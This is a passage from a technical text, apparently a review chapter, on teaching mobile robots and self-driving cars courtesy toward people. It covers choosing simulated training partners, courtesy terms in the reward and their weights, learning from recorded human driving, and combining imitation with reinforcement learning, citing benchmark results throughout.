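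Suppose the robot is in a corridor 3 metres wide, and its uncertainty about a pedestrian's sideways position grows by 40 centimetres in each direction every second. After four seconds, the region the pedestrian might occupy is 3.2 metres wide and blocks the corridor, even though the pedestrian will take up only about half a metre of it.

Better predictions help in this example but not in a dense crowd. People standing close together often move apart only when somebody approaches, so even a perfect forecast of what they would do without the robot would show no gap. To address this, Trautman made the planner expect people to cooperate, so that its predictions depend on what the robot does.

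The invisible setting keeps the robot from learning to be pushy by training it among simulated people who never make room for it. But the assumption that nobody will make room is also what makes planners freeze. The visible setting corrects that assumption but restores the robot's incentive to push.

How often robots freeze or crash depends heavily on how crowded the space is. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested six controllers among 11 to 21 rule-based pedestrians in a square 3 metres wide. Even with 11 pedestrians, the crowd is nearly nine times as dense as in CrowdNav++. The learned controllers were trained with 11 to 16 pedestrians, so crowds of 17 or more were new to them. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

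| Controller | 11 pedestrians | 17 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' policy | 96.2 | 94.0 | 86.4 |
| Recurrent network with similar inputs | 91.2 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 87.8 | 74.8 |
| Social force model | 42.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| DS-RNN, the 2020 network of Liu and colleagues | 43.6 | 28.2 | 12.0 |
| SARL, the 2018 network of Chen and colleagues | 47.0 | 28.0 | 9.8 |

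ORCA stayed fairly safe but froze more often as the crowd grew, even though it was given everyone's exact position and velocity. DS-RNN and SARL collided often and also froze more in denser crowds, so freezing more does not always mean colliding less. Zhang and colleagues' own policy stood still in less than 1% of time steps. The comparison may understate how well SARL performs, because Zhang and colleagues retrained it with a different learning algorithm from the one its designers used.

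Much of their policy's advantage comes from how it represents the crowd. It receives the nearest pedestrians in order of distance, up to a fixed number, and the remaining input slots always hold the same filler value. When Zhang and colleagues removed that limit, nothing changed with up to 15 pedestrians, but success fell to 25% with 17 and to 2% with 21. Input slots that had held only filler in training now held data. A builder therefore has to choose the number of simulated people as carefully as their behavior, and should test with more people than the robot met in training.

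### Self-play cars in unfamiliar traffic

Cars trained by self-play practice with partners that react, and both sides learn. But the cars can adapt too closely to those partners, as Distelzweig and colleagues found when they tested their near-perfect self-play cars in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The tests are part of BehaviorBench, a benchmark they released in May 2026.

BehaviorBench takes its starting positions from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues scored the recordings for interactions, such as crossing paths and near-collisions, and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes. In each scene, the tested planner drives one car and a traffic model drives the others. The benchmark counts a collision as the tested car's fault if that car runs into a vehicle ahead, but not if it is standing still or if another car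 hits it from behind while it keeps its lane.

The traffic can consist of copies of the self-play planner, Intelligent Driver Model cars, replayed recordings, or cars driven by SMART, a model trained by behavior cloning on human driving. There are also aggressive, normal and cautious cars, all driven by one network that takes different reward weights as input for each kind. This network also learned through self-play.

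These are the results for the self-play planner with the simple reward:

| Other cars | At-fault collisions (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.5 | 96.9 |
| Aggressive | 0.9 | 96.2 |
| Normal | 3.4 | 88.8 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0 | 80.2 |
| SMART | 4.6 | 81.5 |
| Cautious | 5.9 | 76.0 |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2 | 63.7 |

With 1,000 scenes per row, the difference between 5 collisions among copies and 40 with the Intelligent Driver Model is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 40 and 46 could be chance. The last row overstates the danger because replayed cars cannot brake.

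The planner did worse with cautious cars than with aggressive ones, probably because the aggressive cars drive more like its copies. Their reward, like the planner's, puts little weight on collisions and comfort. Cautious cars may hesitate where a copy would have gone ahead, and so end up in the planner's way. A car trained only with assertive partners may therefore be most dangerous to polite drivers.

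But self-play traffic was easier for other planners too, so overfitting to copies does not explain the whole gap. SMART, used as a planner, caused collisions in 14.3% of scenes with Intelligent Driver Model cars but in only 3.5% with self-play cars. Self-play cars can steer around a planner's mistake, while Intelligent Driver Model cars follow their lane and only speed up or brake. Still, the self-play planner's collision rate differed eightfold between the two kinds of traffic, compared with about fourfold for SMART.

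The benchmark also includes a rule-based planner, PDM, that behaves something like a freezing robot. It assumes that other cars keep their current velocity, and it cannot change lanes. With Intelligent Driver Model traffic, PDM caused collisions in 1.7% of scenes but reached its goal in only 25%. In cautious traffic, where other cars blocked its way, it reached its goal in 17%. Distelzweig and colleagues combined PDM with the self-play policy. PDM drives whenever it has an acceptable plan, and otherwise the combined planner chooses among the self-play policy's eight most likely actions. With Intelligent Driver Model traffic, this combination caused collisions in 0.5% of scenes and reached the goal in 67%.

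Like CARLA, BehaviorBench does not measure courtesy. Its comfort score covers only the tested car, so a planner that makes everyone else brake hard can still get a perfect comfort score. The simulator does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs.

### Whether realistic partners are the best ones to train with

The obvious fix is to train with the most human-like partners available. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues tested whether this works in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (October 2026), which studied highway driving and a person handing an object to a robot.

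For the highway, Jiang and colleagues built eight kinds of simulated driver. Three follow traffic formulas, including the Intelligent Driver Model, with parameters fitted to the highD recordings. Another three are neural networks trained on the same data, and the last two accelerate and steer at random. The researchers trained a separate car with each kind and rewarded it for driving fast and safely. They then tested every car with all eight kinds, fitting the test versions to recordings they had held back.

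They also rated each simulated driver with standard measures of how closely generated behavior matches human data. They judged each measure by how much reward the robot lost when it trained with the partner that measure ranked first, on a scale from 0 for the best partner to 1 for the worst. One measure averages the differences between human and simulated distributions of features such as speed and following distance. The partner it ranked first was the best one on the highway (0.00) but the worst one in the handover task (1.00). No measure did well in both tasks under all the settings they tried.

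Training with the same kind of driver used in the test did not guarantee the best result either. When tested among Intelligent Driver Model cars, the car that had trained with them earned an average reward of 26.9, and five of the other seven cars earned more. Three of those five had trained with the neural-network drivers, which drove very badly: the simplest of these networks had a crash rate of 63% and left the road 75% of the time.

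Jiang and colleagues suggest that bad drivers provide useful practice in difficult situations, as long as their behavior has some structure. The random drivers crashed even more, and the cars that trained with them performed poorly. Cars that trained with the orderly formula-based drivers tended to do badly among the neural-network drivers.

Realism may still be useful. The averaged feature measure is a poor guide to it, since the network that scored best on that measure left the road 75% of the time. The formula-based drivers looked the most human to the researchers. The tests also used only simulated drivers, including the random ones, so a car could raise its average by coping with behavior it would never meet on a real road.

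The choice of reward matters even more for courtesy. A partner counted as useful in this study if the resulting car drove fast without crashing, and a car could do that by making others brake. The study is a good reason to try several partners, but the builder has to compare the resulting robots on how they treat people as well as on reward.

### Comparing and mixing partners

The table lists what a robot can learn from each kind of partner if its reward has no courtesy term, and which failures the builder can miss if they also test with that kind of partner.

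| Partner | What the robot can learn | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot, as in the invisible setting | To keep out of people's way without relying on them | Freezing or detours where real people would make room, and any inconvenience to them |
| Always yields, like visible ORCA pedestrians facing a robot that won't | That people make room | Barging, which looks fast and safe |
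| Copies of the robot, as in self-play | To negotiate with someone who also adapts | Private conventions, and trouble with more hesitant drivers |
| Replayed recordings | To fit in with human routes, speeds and gaps | How people would have reacted, including whether they would have had to brake |
| Models learned from recordings | To expect roughly human reactions in ordinary situations | Wrong reactions to behavior that is rare in the recordings |

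The last row needs particular care with robots. The recordings used to train a pedestrian model show people avoiding each other, but perhaps never avoiding a delivery cart. The simulated pedestrian's reaction to a cart that cuts in front of it is therefore a guess, and if it gives way too readily, reward training will teach the robot to exploit that. Learned pedestrians also make mistakes. In a test by Xia and colleagues, theirs collided with others 7.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% when the social force model chose the paths.

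Since every partner leaves something out, mixing them is a sensible default. The simplest mixture for a crowd makes the robot visible to most pedestrians and invisible to the rest. With Chen and colleagues' reward, we can estimate how many should ignore it. Suppose the goal lies just beyond a pedestrian, and waiting for that person takes one second. Waiting is worth 0.9. If a fraction q of pedestrians ignores the robot and barging into one of them always ends in a collision, barging is worth

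(1 − q) · 1 − q · 0.25

which falls below 0.9 once q exceeds 0.08. Under these assumptions, barging stops paying when about one pedestrian in twelve does not react, and the robot can still learn from the other eleven that people make room. Gigaflow's occasionally inattentive cars applied a similar idea to driving.

The estimate fails if the robot can tell the two kinds of pedestrian apart. It could drive toward someone, watch whether they begin to step aside, and continue only if they do. This would be safe in the simulator, but people in a real corridor would find it unpleasant. Varying how early the pedestrians react, and letting some of them change their minds, would make this test less reliable for the robot. The builder should also keep at least one kind of pedestrian out of training, because a robot that has learned to exploit the pedestrians it trained with may look well behaved until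 it meets a different kind.

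## Writing courtesy into the reward and setting its weight

Training partners that don't always make room can teach a robot that barging in sometimes ends in a collision, but not that a driver who brakes hard to prevent the collision is worse off. To learn that, the robot needs a reward term that changes when the driver brakes. Sun and colleagues built such a term from the other driver's own cost function. Researchers who work on crowds have mostly written theirs by hand, as distances to keep or sides to pass on. The weight on each term determines how much of its own progress the robot gives up for other people, and choosing it is often harder than writing the term.

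### The other driver's extra cost

Sun and colleagues work with costs, which the car minimizes, instead of rewards. Their model gives the human driver a cost, C_H, that rises when the driver departs from the desired speed, moves jerkily, comes close to other cars or is far from the goal. The robot's own cost, C_self, has the same ingredients. For each plan it considers, the robot calculates how the human would best respond and what the human's cost would then be. It compares this with C_alt, the lowest cost the human could have had in an alternative world:

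C_court = max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_robot = C_self + λ · C_court

The courtesy term C_court is the extra cost that the robot's plan causes the human, and λ is the term's weight. With λ = 0, the robot plans without counting that extra cost.

In an invented merge, suppose the three options have these costs:

| Plan | Robot's own cost | Extra cost to the other driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 2 | 4 | 2 + 4λ |
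| Leave a wider gap | 3 | 1 | 3 + λ |
| Merge behind | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The robot cuts in when the weight λ is below 1/3, because 2 + 4λ is then less than 3 + λ. It takes the wider gap when λ is between 1/3 and 1, and merges behind when λ is above 1, because 3 + λ is then greater than 4.

Each threshold is the robot's loss divided by the other driver's gain. Leaving the wider gap instead of cutting in lowers the robot's reward by 1 and raises the other driver's by 3, so the robot leaves the gap once the driver's reward counts at least a third as much as its own. Changing the weight between 1/3 and 1 has no effect. A real planner can choose among many gap sizes, so its gap widens gradually as the weight rises, but the switch from merging ahead to merging behind is still abrupt. A builder who tries two weights and sees no difference may have picked two on the same side of a threshold.

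The formula requires a cost function that describes what the other driver minds. Sun and colleagues gave the robot the human's true cost function, but a car on the road has to estimate it. An estimate that halves every human cost has the same effect as halving λ. Their planner also covered only the next second, in ten steps of 0.1 seconds, so it left out any later inconvenience.

### Choosing the alternative world

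Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives for calculating C_alt:

- **Robot absent:** the human drives as if the robot were not on the road.
- **Robot fully helpful:** the robot does whatever lowers the human's cost the most.
- **Robot carrying on:** the robot keeps doing what it was already doing, such as holding its speed.

For a merge, all three give the same result, because the human would have continued undisturbed. They differ when the human is turning right onto a road and the robot is approaching from the left and going straight.

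Suppose the human's cost is 3 for waiting and 0 for turning at once, and the robot's cost for slowing down to let the human go first is 1. If the alternative is that the robot is absent or fully helpful, the human could turn at once, so C_alt is 0. Going first then adds 3λ to the robot's cost, so the robot yields once λ exceeds 1/3. If the alternative is that the robot carries on, the human has to wait anyway, so C_alt is 3. Going first then adds no inconvenience, and yielding earns no credit because the max(0, …) ignores any improvement over the alternative, so the robot goes first however large λ is. Sun and colleagues got the same two results in simulation.

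The choice between the two alternatives depends on who has the right of way. If the human has a yield sign, the carrying-on alternative fits, because the human should expect the robot to keep going. At an unmarked intersection in much of Europe, drivers give way to traffic from the right, so a human coming from the robot's right should go first and the robot-absent alternative fits better. A builder could program the robot to choose the alternative based on signs and lane markings. Without some such rule, a robot with a large λ would keep giving up its priority, which can confuse the drivers behind it.

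The carrying-on alternative takes the robot's current behavior as the standard, so a robot already approaching too fast can keep doing so without penalty.

Sun and colleagues rejected a simpler formula, C_self + λ · C_H, because it would penalize the robot for costs it did not cause. But C_alt is fixed when the robot chooses a plan, and subtracting a fixed number from every plan's cost does not change which plan has the lowest cost. The comparison with C_alt therefore affects the choice only when max(0, …) replaces a negative difference with zero. This never happens with the fully helpful alternative, because no plan can leave the human better off than a robot devoted to helping them would, so that version picks the same plans as the rejected formula.

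This helps explain their oddest result. An obstacle blocks the robot's lane, so the robot has to enter the oncoming lane, where a human is approaching. A third car is waiting behind the robot. With a high enough λ and the fully helpful alternative, the robot backs up to block the third car until the human has passed, because the third car's interference with the human counts against the robot even though the robot did not cause it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior may not be practical on real roads.

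### Courtesy to several people

In that simulation the robot was courteous only to the human, so its reward included no penalty for inconveniencing the third car. The same problem arises in ordinary merges. Suppose that in the invented merge, the robot must slow down to merge behind, imposing a cost of 2 on the driver following it in its current lane. With λ = 1.5, a robot that counts only the driver in the target lane merges behind, because the total is 4, compared with 4.5 for leaving the wider gap. This spares that driver a cost of 1 but imposes a cost of 2 on the driver following the robot. If the robot counts both drivers, the total for merging behind rises to 7, so it leaves the wider gap instead.

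A courtesy term can cover several people by adding up the inconvenience to each, but many small delays can then outweigh one large one. Suppose a delivery robot can either slow ten pedestrians by half a second each or make one pedestrian wait four seconds. A robot that minimizes total delay would make the one person wait, since four seconds is less than the ten pedestrians' combined five, whereas a robot that minimizes the largest individual delay would slow the ten. Sun and colleagues leave the case of several people to future work. More data would not settle which rule to use, because the choice depends on what counts as fair.

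### Estimating the weight from recordings

Human drivers already make this trade-off, so recordings of their driving provide information about λ. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the costs that would make the recorded behavior a good choice.

Suppose that 100 recorded drivers faced the invented merge, and that 21 cut in, 47 left the wider gap and 32 merged behind. No single λ makes all three choices optimal. *Maximum-entropy* IRL handles this by assuming that people choose cheaper plans more often, but not always. The probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost:

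P(plan) = exp(−C(plan)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−C) over all plans and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 0, the model predicts that 67 drivers cut in, 24 leave the wider gap and 9 merge behind. It expects an average inconvenience of 2.9 per merge, but the recorded average is only 1.3. Raising λ makes inconvenient plans less likely, and the best fit is the λ at which the two averages match. Here that is about 0.6, which predicts 21, 47 and 32.

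Finding λ for real trajectories is harder because a car can follow infinitely many, which makes Z an integral. Sun and colleagues approximated the cost around each recorded trajectory by a quadratic, which gives the integral a closed-form solution. The approximation assumes that no small change to the recorded trajectory would have lowered its cost.

The NGSIM result mentioned earlier comes from applying this method to 153 left lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. Sun and colleagues fitted the weights of two cost functions on 100 of them and kept the other 53 for testing. One cost function contained only the driver's own concerns, and the other also contained the courtesy term.

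The courteous cost function fitted the training data better, as a model with an extra adjustable weight normally would. The other 53 lane changes were a more informative test. For each one, Sun and colleagues planned a trajectory with each cost function and measured its average distance from the human driver's. The courteous trajectories were closer to the human ones and left the following driver a larger gap.

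The fitted weights are hard to interpret individually. Adding a courtesy term cut the weight on speed from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on jerk from 580 to 67,000. The courtesy weight was 98,900. None of these numbers measures how courteous Californian drivers are, because each depends on the units of its term and on which other terms are in the model. For the same reason, a builder can't reuse the courtesy weight from one cost function in another.

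A bigger problem is that IRL estimates how courteous the recorded drivers were, which may not be how courteous people want a robot to be. If many of the drivers squeezed into small gaps, as they did in the German lane changes described earlier, a robot using the fitted weight will do the same. IRL also fits one set of weights to everyone, so λ would be 0.6 whether the 100 invented drivers were equally courteous people who sometimes choose badly or a mixture of very courteous and very rude ones.

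Sun and colleagues themselves warn about the first of these problems and suggest that a designer might set the weight above the human level, particularly for a car with no passengers. That seems sensible, since nobody in an empty car is losing time. But deciding how many seconds of a passenger's time to trade for one second of a stranger's is a value judgment. Recordings of what drivers currently give up for each other are a useful starting point, but someone still has to decide whether a robot should give up more.

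### Learning to yield at a doorway

The IRL methods described so far need a list of terms to weigh. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network to produce the reward directly. Their robot has to pass through a narrow doorway while a person comes through from the other side.

The network receives an image of the scene from above, the recent paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. It outputs a map with a reward for every 10-centimetre square in a 6-by-6-metre area. Training compares how often the demonstrator visited each square with how often a robot following the current map would visit it, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. As in the merge, this matches averages, but of visits to each square rather than of inconvenience.

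The researchers had only 15 demonstrations, so they created more by varying the robot's starting position. The added demonstrations made the reward map noisy, with isolated squares where the robot could get stuck. To smooth the map, the researchers added a term that penalizes differences in reward between neighboring squares.

They then ran each method five times on 13 new combinations of starting points and goals in the same simulated scene. The person never backed off. A robot that used ORCA to follow the shortest path got stuck facing the person in 10 of the 13 combinations. A rule-based version detected the deadlock, returned to its starting point and waited there. It succeeded in about 82% of runs, as did the learned reward without smoothing. With smoothing, the learned reward succeeded in 92% of runs.

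In 65 runs, the difference between success rates of 82% and 92% is about seven successes, so it could be partly luck. The delays are more relevant to courtesy. When somebody had to yield, the rule-based robot delayed the person about 20 seconds more than the learned one did. The rule-based robot first drove into the deadlock, then retreated to a place that could still be in the person's way. The learned robot stopped early, in a spot that left room. A designer could write a rule for one doorway, but would have to work out a good waiting place for every new layout.

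However, all the study's runs took place in one scene with one simulated person, so it did not test new layouts. A learned reward map is also harder to check than a list of terms. A builder can see that the robot waits beside the door, but not whether it would still wait for someone walking more slowly.

### Inferring constraints instead of costs

A large enough gain can always outweigh a penalty. If driving on the hard shoulder carries a penalty of 5, a car that gains more than 5 by doing it will do it. Some human habits look more like fixed limits, and *constraint inference* is a way to estimate those limits from recordings of human behavior.

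Suppose the invented merge had a fourth option, passing everybody on the shoulder, which costs the driver 1 and inconveniences nobody. With λ = 0.6, the maximum-entropy model would predict that 86% of drivers use the shoulder, but none of the 100 recorded drivers did. The shoulder may have a high cost that the model lacks, or drivers may treat it as forbidden. Removing the option makes every recorded merge about seven times as likely under the model, because the probability assigned to the shoulder goes to the options that drivers chose.

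A simple version of the method starts with a list of candidate constraints, such as staying off the shoulder, not crossing a solid line or keeping at least a metre from cyclists. It discards any constraint that the recorded drivers broke. From the rest, it adds the one that rules out the most behavior that was predicted but not seen in the recordings, then recalculates the probabilities and repeats. It has to stop when the gains become small, because otherwise it would eventually forbid everything that the drivers happened not to do.

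Constraints suit a planner that fixes its safety limits first and then picks the most courteous plan within them. But inferring constraints from recorded driving can rule out behavior that is merely rare. If no recorded driver had to cross a solid line to get around a fallen cyclist, the inferred constraints may forbid crossing it, and the robot would stop behind the cyclist indefinitely. This method can also miss rules that people often break. A single rolling stop in the recordings would eliminate the constraint of stopping fully at stop signs, unless the builder tolerates some violations, which requires choosing how many.

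### Hand-written terms for crowds

A robot among pedestrians rarely knows what each person is trying to do, so it is hard to calculate how much it inconveniences them. Designers usually penalize something easier to measure, such as getting too close. CrowdNav, for example, penalizes the robot for coming within 20 centimetres of someone. Unlike the courtesy formula, this kind of penalty still works when the simulated people do not react to the robot, because it depends only on distance. For the same reason, it misses the detours people make farther away from the robot.

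Conventions such as which side to pass on need a different kind of reward term, because a courtesy term based on cost doesn't favor either side. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Chen, Everett and colleagues, a different team from the one behind CrowdNav, first trained simulated robots without a preferred side. The robots still developed a convention, but it was not a human one, because they passed each other on the right and also tended to overtake on the right.

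The researchers then added a small penalty for being in the wrong position relative to the nearest other robot. For right-hand passing, the penalty applies when the other robot is coming toward the first, between 1 and 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right. The first robot can avoid the penalty by moving right early, so that the other passes on its left. Similar penalty zones cover overtaking and crossing.

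The table shows how strongly the robots preferred the right-hand convention, in percent, on 200 random test cases. Fifty would mean no preference.

| Test | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, no convention term | 90 | 68 | 37 |
| Two robots, right-hand term | 98 | 85 | 83 |
| Four robots, no convention term | 67 | 67 | 38 |
| Four robots, right-hand term | 88 | 71 | 70 |

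Chen and colleagues report a split of about 85 to 15 in favor of the chosen convention in their two-robot tests. Robots trained on the mirror-image penalty preferred the left about as strongly. Because the robots are also trained to save time, they break the convention when following it would require a long detour. A larger penalty would make them break it less often. With two robots, the convention raised the average delay from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds.

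The exact shape of the zones mattered little, since a robot that behaves well stays out of them. Zones 30% smaller led to a similar policy, but the robots needed 1,250 training episodes to learn it instead of 700. Zones that were too large could make training unstable. The researchers also had to mirror some training trajectories, because robots that had settled on one side seldom tried the other. Without mirroring, some robots still passed on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes.

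Chen and colleagues put the right-hand version on a real vehicle, which drove to ten goals in a busy university building at 1.2 m/s. About ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene. This is good evidence that the vehicle was safe enough for the building. On courtesy, they report only that it "generally respected social norms", and do not say how often it passed people on each side.

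#### A discomfort map with a weight

A fixed distance treats the space behind a person like the space in front, although most people would probably rather have a robot pass behind them. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, used a map of discomfort that two of them, with other researchers, had earlier fitted to experiments with people. The discomfort F between a robot and a person at distance d is

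F = I_robot · I_person / d²

where each I is larger in the direction that the robot or person is facing. The formula caps F at very short distances. With the fitted numbers, a robot directly in front of someone causes 40 to 50% more discomfort than one at the same distance directly behind, if the robot's own orientation toward the person is the same.

At every step of 45 centimetres, the robot earns up to 1 for progress toward its goal, pays 1 for the energy it uses and pays a weight σ times the total discomfort. (The printed formula adds the discomfort to the reward instead of subtracting it. The text makes clear that the term is meant as a penalty, but a builder who copied the formula would train a robot to crowd people.)

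With the weight σ set to 0, the robot took the shortest path, and with larger weights it made wider detours. Kou and colleagues chose 0.5 and considered the behavior at 2 overly conservative. They also checked whether the direction people face made a difference. In 42 scenes with a person standing between the robot and its goal, the robot passed in front of the person 5 times with the full version and 23 times without the facing term.

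In a virtual reality test, 30 students and staff members each stood still, alone or with two others, while a virtual agent walked past, and then rated its path from 1 to 5. RLSLM averaged 4.21, which was 1.12 points above the better of two older rule-based methods, one of which was ORCA.

The gap is large enough to take seriously, but it is evidence about a narrow question. The participants were not going anywhere, so the agent couldn't slow them down or make them change course. The rating scale also mixed politeness with efficiency, since its top score described a path as both considerate and "highly rational". Kou and colleagues did not compare RLSLM with any other learned method.

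The weight might not work in a busier place either. Discomfort adds up over everyone nearby, and these scenes contained at most three people. Among 20 people, the same σ could make the discomfort outweigh any progress and leave the robot standing still or taking long detours.

### Gigaflow and adjustable weights

Each reward so far uses one fixed weight for its social term, so a builder who wants to try another has to train again. Gigaflow avoids this with randomized weights, an idea that the Tartu training later copied. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used these values, drawing a new number from each range for every car at the start of an episode:

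| Reward or penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | Always 1, within a radius of 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 per step |
| Driving along the lane's direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Staying near a preferred position in the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075, up to 0.5 m off center |
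| Reversing | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Moving forward at more than 2.5 m/s | Always 0.0025 |
| Time spent moving | Always 0.000025 |

The time penalty stops when the car is stationary, so the car loses less reward by waiting at lights and intersections. Each car has access only to its own weights, so it has to cope with drivers whose priorities it can't observe. The builder can choose the weights after training, without retraining the car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting them until the car matches an ideal recorded driver, which would be another way to set weights from human data.

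The resulting cars rarely crashed. With weights chosen for safety, they averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents when driving among copies of themselves. In Waymax, where the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier method they list.

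The cars' speeds were less human. On the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how closely simulated traffic matches recordings, Gigaflow scored 0.62 overall, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving and 0.50 for a policy under which nobody moves. For speed alone, Gigaflow scored 0.26, while the models trained on recordings scored between 0.33 and 0.48. That is still impressive for a policy that had never seen human driving, but speed is one of the things people nearby are most likely to notice.

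Apart from the collision weight, none of the adjustable weights concerns how the car affects other people. More cautious settings can make a Gigaflow car gentler, which may inconvenience people less, but no setting penalizes the car for making others brake. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues sampled 200 combinations of weights and looked at which settings changed the car's path most. The preferred position in the lane had the largest effect, and the collision weight was not among the top six.

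A builder could randomize λ, the weight on the courtesy term, but would have to choose its range carefully. In the invented merge, a range from 0 to 0.3 would produce only cars that cut in. Sisask and colleagues observed something similar in their Tartu traffic, where weights ran from 0 to 1. Cars with a very low weight on leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, although only 19% of random pairs would include such a car. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that randomization replaces shaping the reward with searching for the right distribution of weights.

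The builder also needs a way to calculate inconvenience during self-play. Gigaflow has a second network that estimates a car's future reward. To see what this network responds to, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed other road users one at a time and recorded how the estimate changed. The same method could measure courtesy by subtracting another car's estimate with the robot present from its estimate with the robot removed. A positive result approximates the extra inconvenience in the robot-absent version of the formula. They did not use this measure as a reward, so the idea is untested. It would also measure inconvenience by the self-play car's reward, which may penalize hard braking much less than a person would.

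Customs that the formula does not cover still need their own terms, and each new term can create a new loophole. Sisask and colleagues propose a penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, which is fairly easy to write because the simulator records where the pedestrian is. For stop lines, they have not found a general way to determine whether a car yielded. A car that slows down near the line may be giving way or taking a sharp turn, and a car that keeps its speed may have had plenty of room. A person watching the recording can usually tell the difference, but the simulator would need a rule that works at every intersection. For customs like this one, Sisask and colleagues suggest adding human driving data to self-play.

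## Combining imitation and reward when there is plenty of human driving data

With enough recordings of human driving, imitation can teach a robot most of the customs, such as giving way, so developers do not have to write a rule for each one. They can then use the reward for what imitation does badly, mainly avoiding crashes. In 2022, Lu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Waymo, tried this with the company's San Francisco data. Their method, BC-SAC, adds behavior cloning (BC) to a standard RL algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Most researchers with this much data now train in two stages instead, imitation first and RL afterwards, but BC-SAC shows most clearly what each contributes.

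### What imitation and reward each contribute

BC-SAC looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[Σ γᵗRₜ] + w · E[log π(a|s)]

The first part is the expected discounted reward, as in ordinary RL. The second is the behavior cloning objective, averaged over recorded situations s and the human's actions a in them. The imitation weight w sets how much the second part counts.

The reward has two terms, both based on distances in metres:

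R = min(d_object − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − d_edge, −2, 0)

Here d_object is the distance to the nearest vehicle, and d_edge is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. A car on the road and at least a metre from both gets a reward of 0. At 40 centimetres from another vehicle, it loses 0.6 per step. On the edge of the road it loses 1, and a metre beyond the edge it loses 2, the maximum for that term. The reward has no terms for reaching the destination, keeping up with traffic, obeying signs or avoiding inconvenience to other drivers.

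In ordinary driving, a car is more than a metre from everything, so its reward is zero whatever it does, and its behaviour depends on the imitation term. If recorded drivers usually merge with a gap of two car lengths, the policy learns to do the same, although a gap of one car length would give the same reward. If the car drifts to within 50 centimetres of a parked truck, where no recorded driver ever was, the imitation term does not cover the situation, but steering away increases the reward. Imitation still has some influence there, because a neural network carries habits over from recorded situations to similar new ones.

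BC-SAC has to learn courtesy almost entirely from imitation, because its reward doesn't penalize a car for cutting in a metre and a half ahead of another driver and making them brake.

Without a bonus for arriving, discounting gives the car no incentive to hurry, and a car trained on this reward alone has little incentive to go anywhere. Discounting also makes the car shortsighted. Lu and colleagues used a discount of 0.92 per step, so if the simulator runs at the recordings' 15 steps per second, a penalty one second away counts only 29% as much as an immediate one.

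### Results in ordinary and difficult scenes

Dangerous scenes are rare in recordings, so Lu and colleagues found them with a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's own planners would crash, or nearly crash, in a simulation of the scene. They ranked 4 million ten-second segments this way and trained on the hardest tenth, which worked best overall. A test run counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. Route progress is the distance the car drove, as a percentage of the recorded driver's distance.

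| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone (SAC) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

MGAIL is an imitation method that trains the policy in the simulator to produce driving that a second network cannot distinguish from the recordings. It has no reward for safety.

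In the hardest 1% of scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than behavior cloning. When Lu and colleagues trained on less data, using only the hardest 1% of segments, behavior cloning failed in 7.66% of the hardest test scenes and BC-SAC in 3.61%.

Across all scenes, however, MGAIL failed less often than BC-SAC, at 2.45% versus 2.81%. With three training runs per method, that difference could be chance, but it widened to 2.48% versus 3.35% when both methods trained on the full dataset. The reward seems to have helped where there was little human driving to imitate, but to have made results somewhat worse where there was plenty.

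### Whether BC-SAC stayed human-like

BC-SAC, the method from Lu and colleagues, covered 12% less distance than the human drivers in the same time, which on a real road would hold up the people behind. This seems to contradict their claim that the method improves safety "without compromising on human-like behavior". Adding a small reward for progress made up much of the lost distance with little effect on safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

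The evidence that BC-SAC drives like a human is a few example scenes and a set of histograms showing how often each policy chose each level of acceleration and each steering angle. RL alone often chose the most extreme values, so it swerved and accelerated abruptly, while BC-SAC's choices were distributed much like those in the recorded human driving. But the histograms pool all situations, so they don't show whether a policy braked or steered when it should have. A policy that ignored ten merging cars and braked gently ten times on an empty road would have the same histogram as a human who braked gently for all ten cars.

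A breakdown of the failures is more informative. Lu and colleagues sorted failures from difficult scenes into six types, and the counts add up to 40 for each method:

| Type of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something with its side | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
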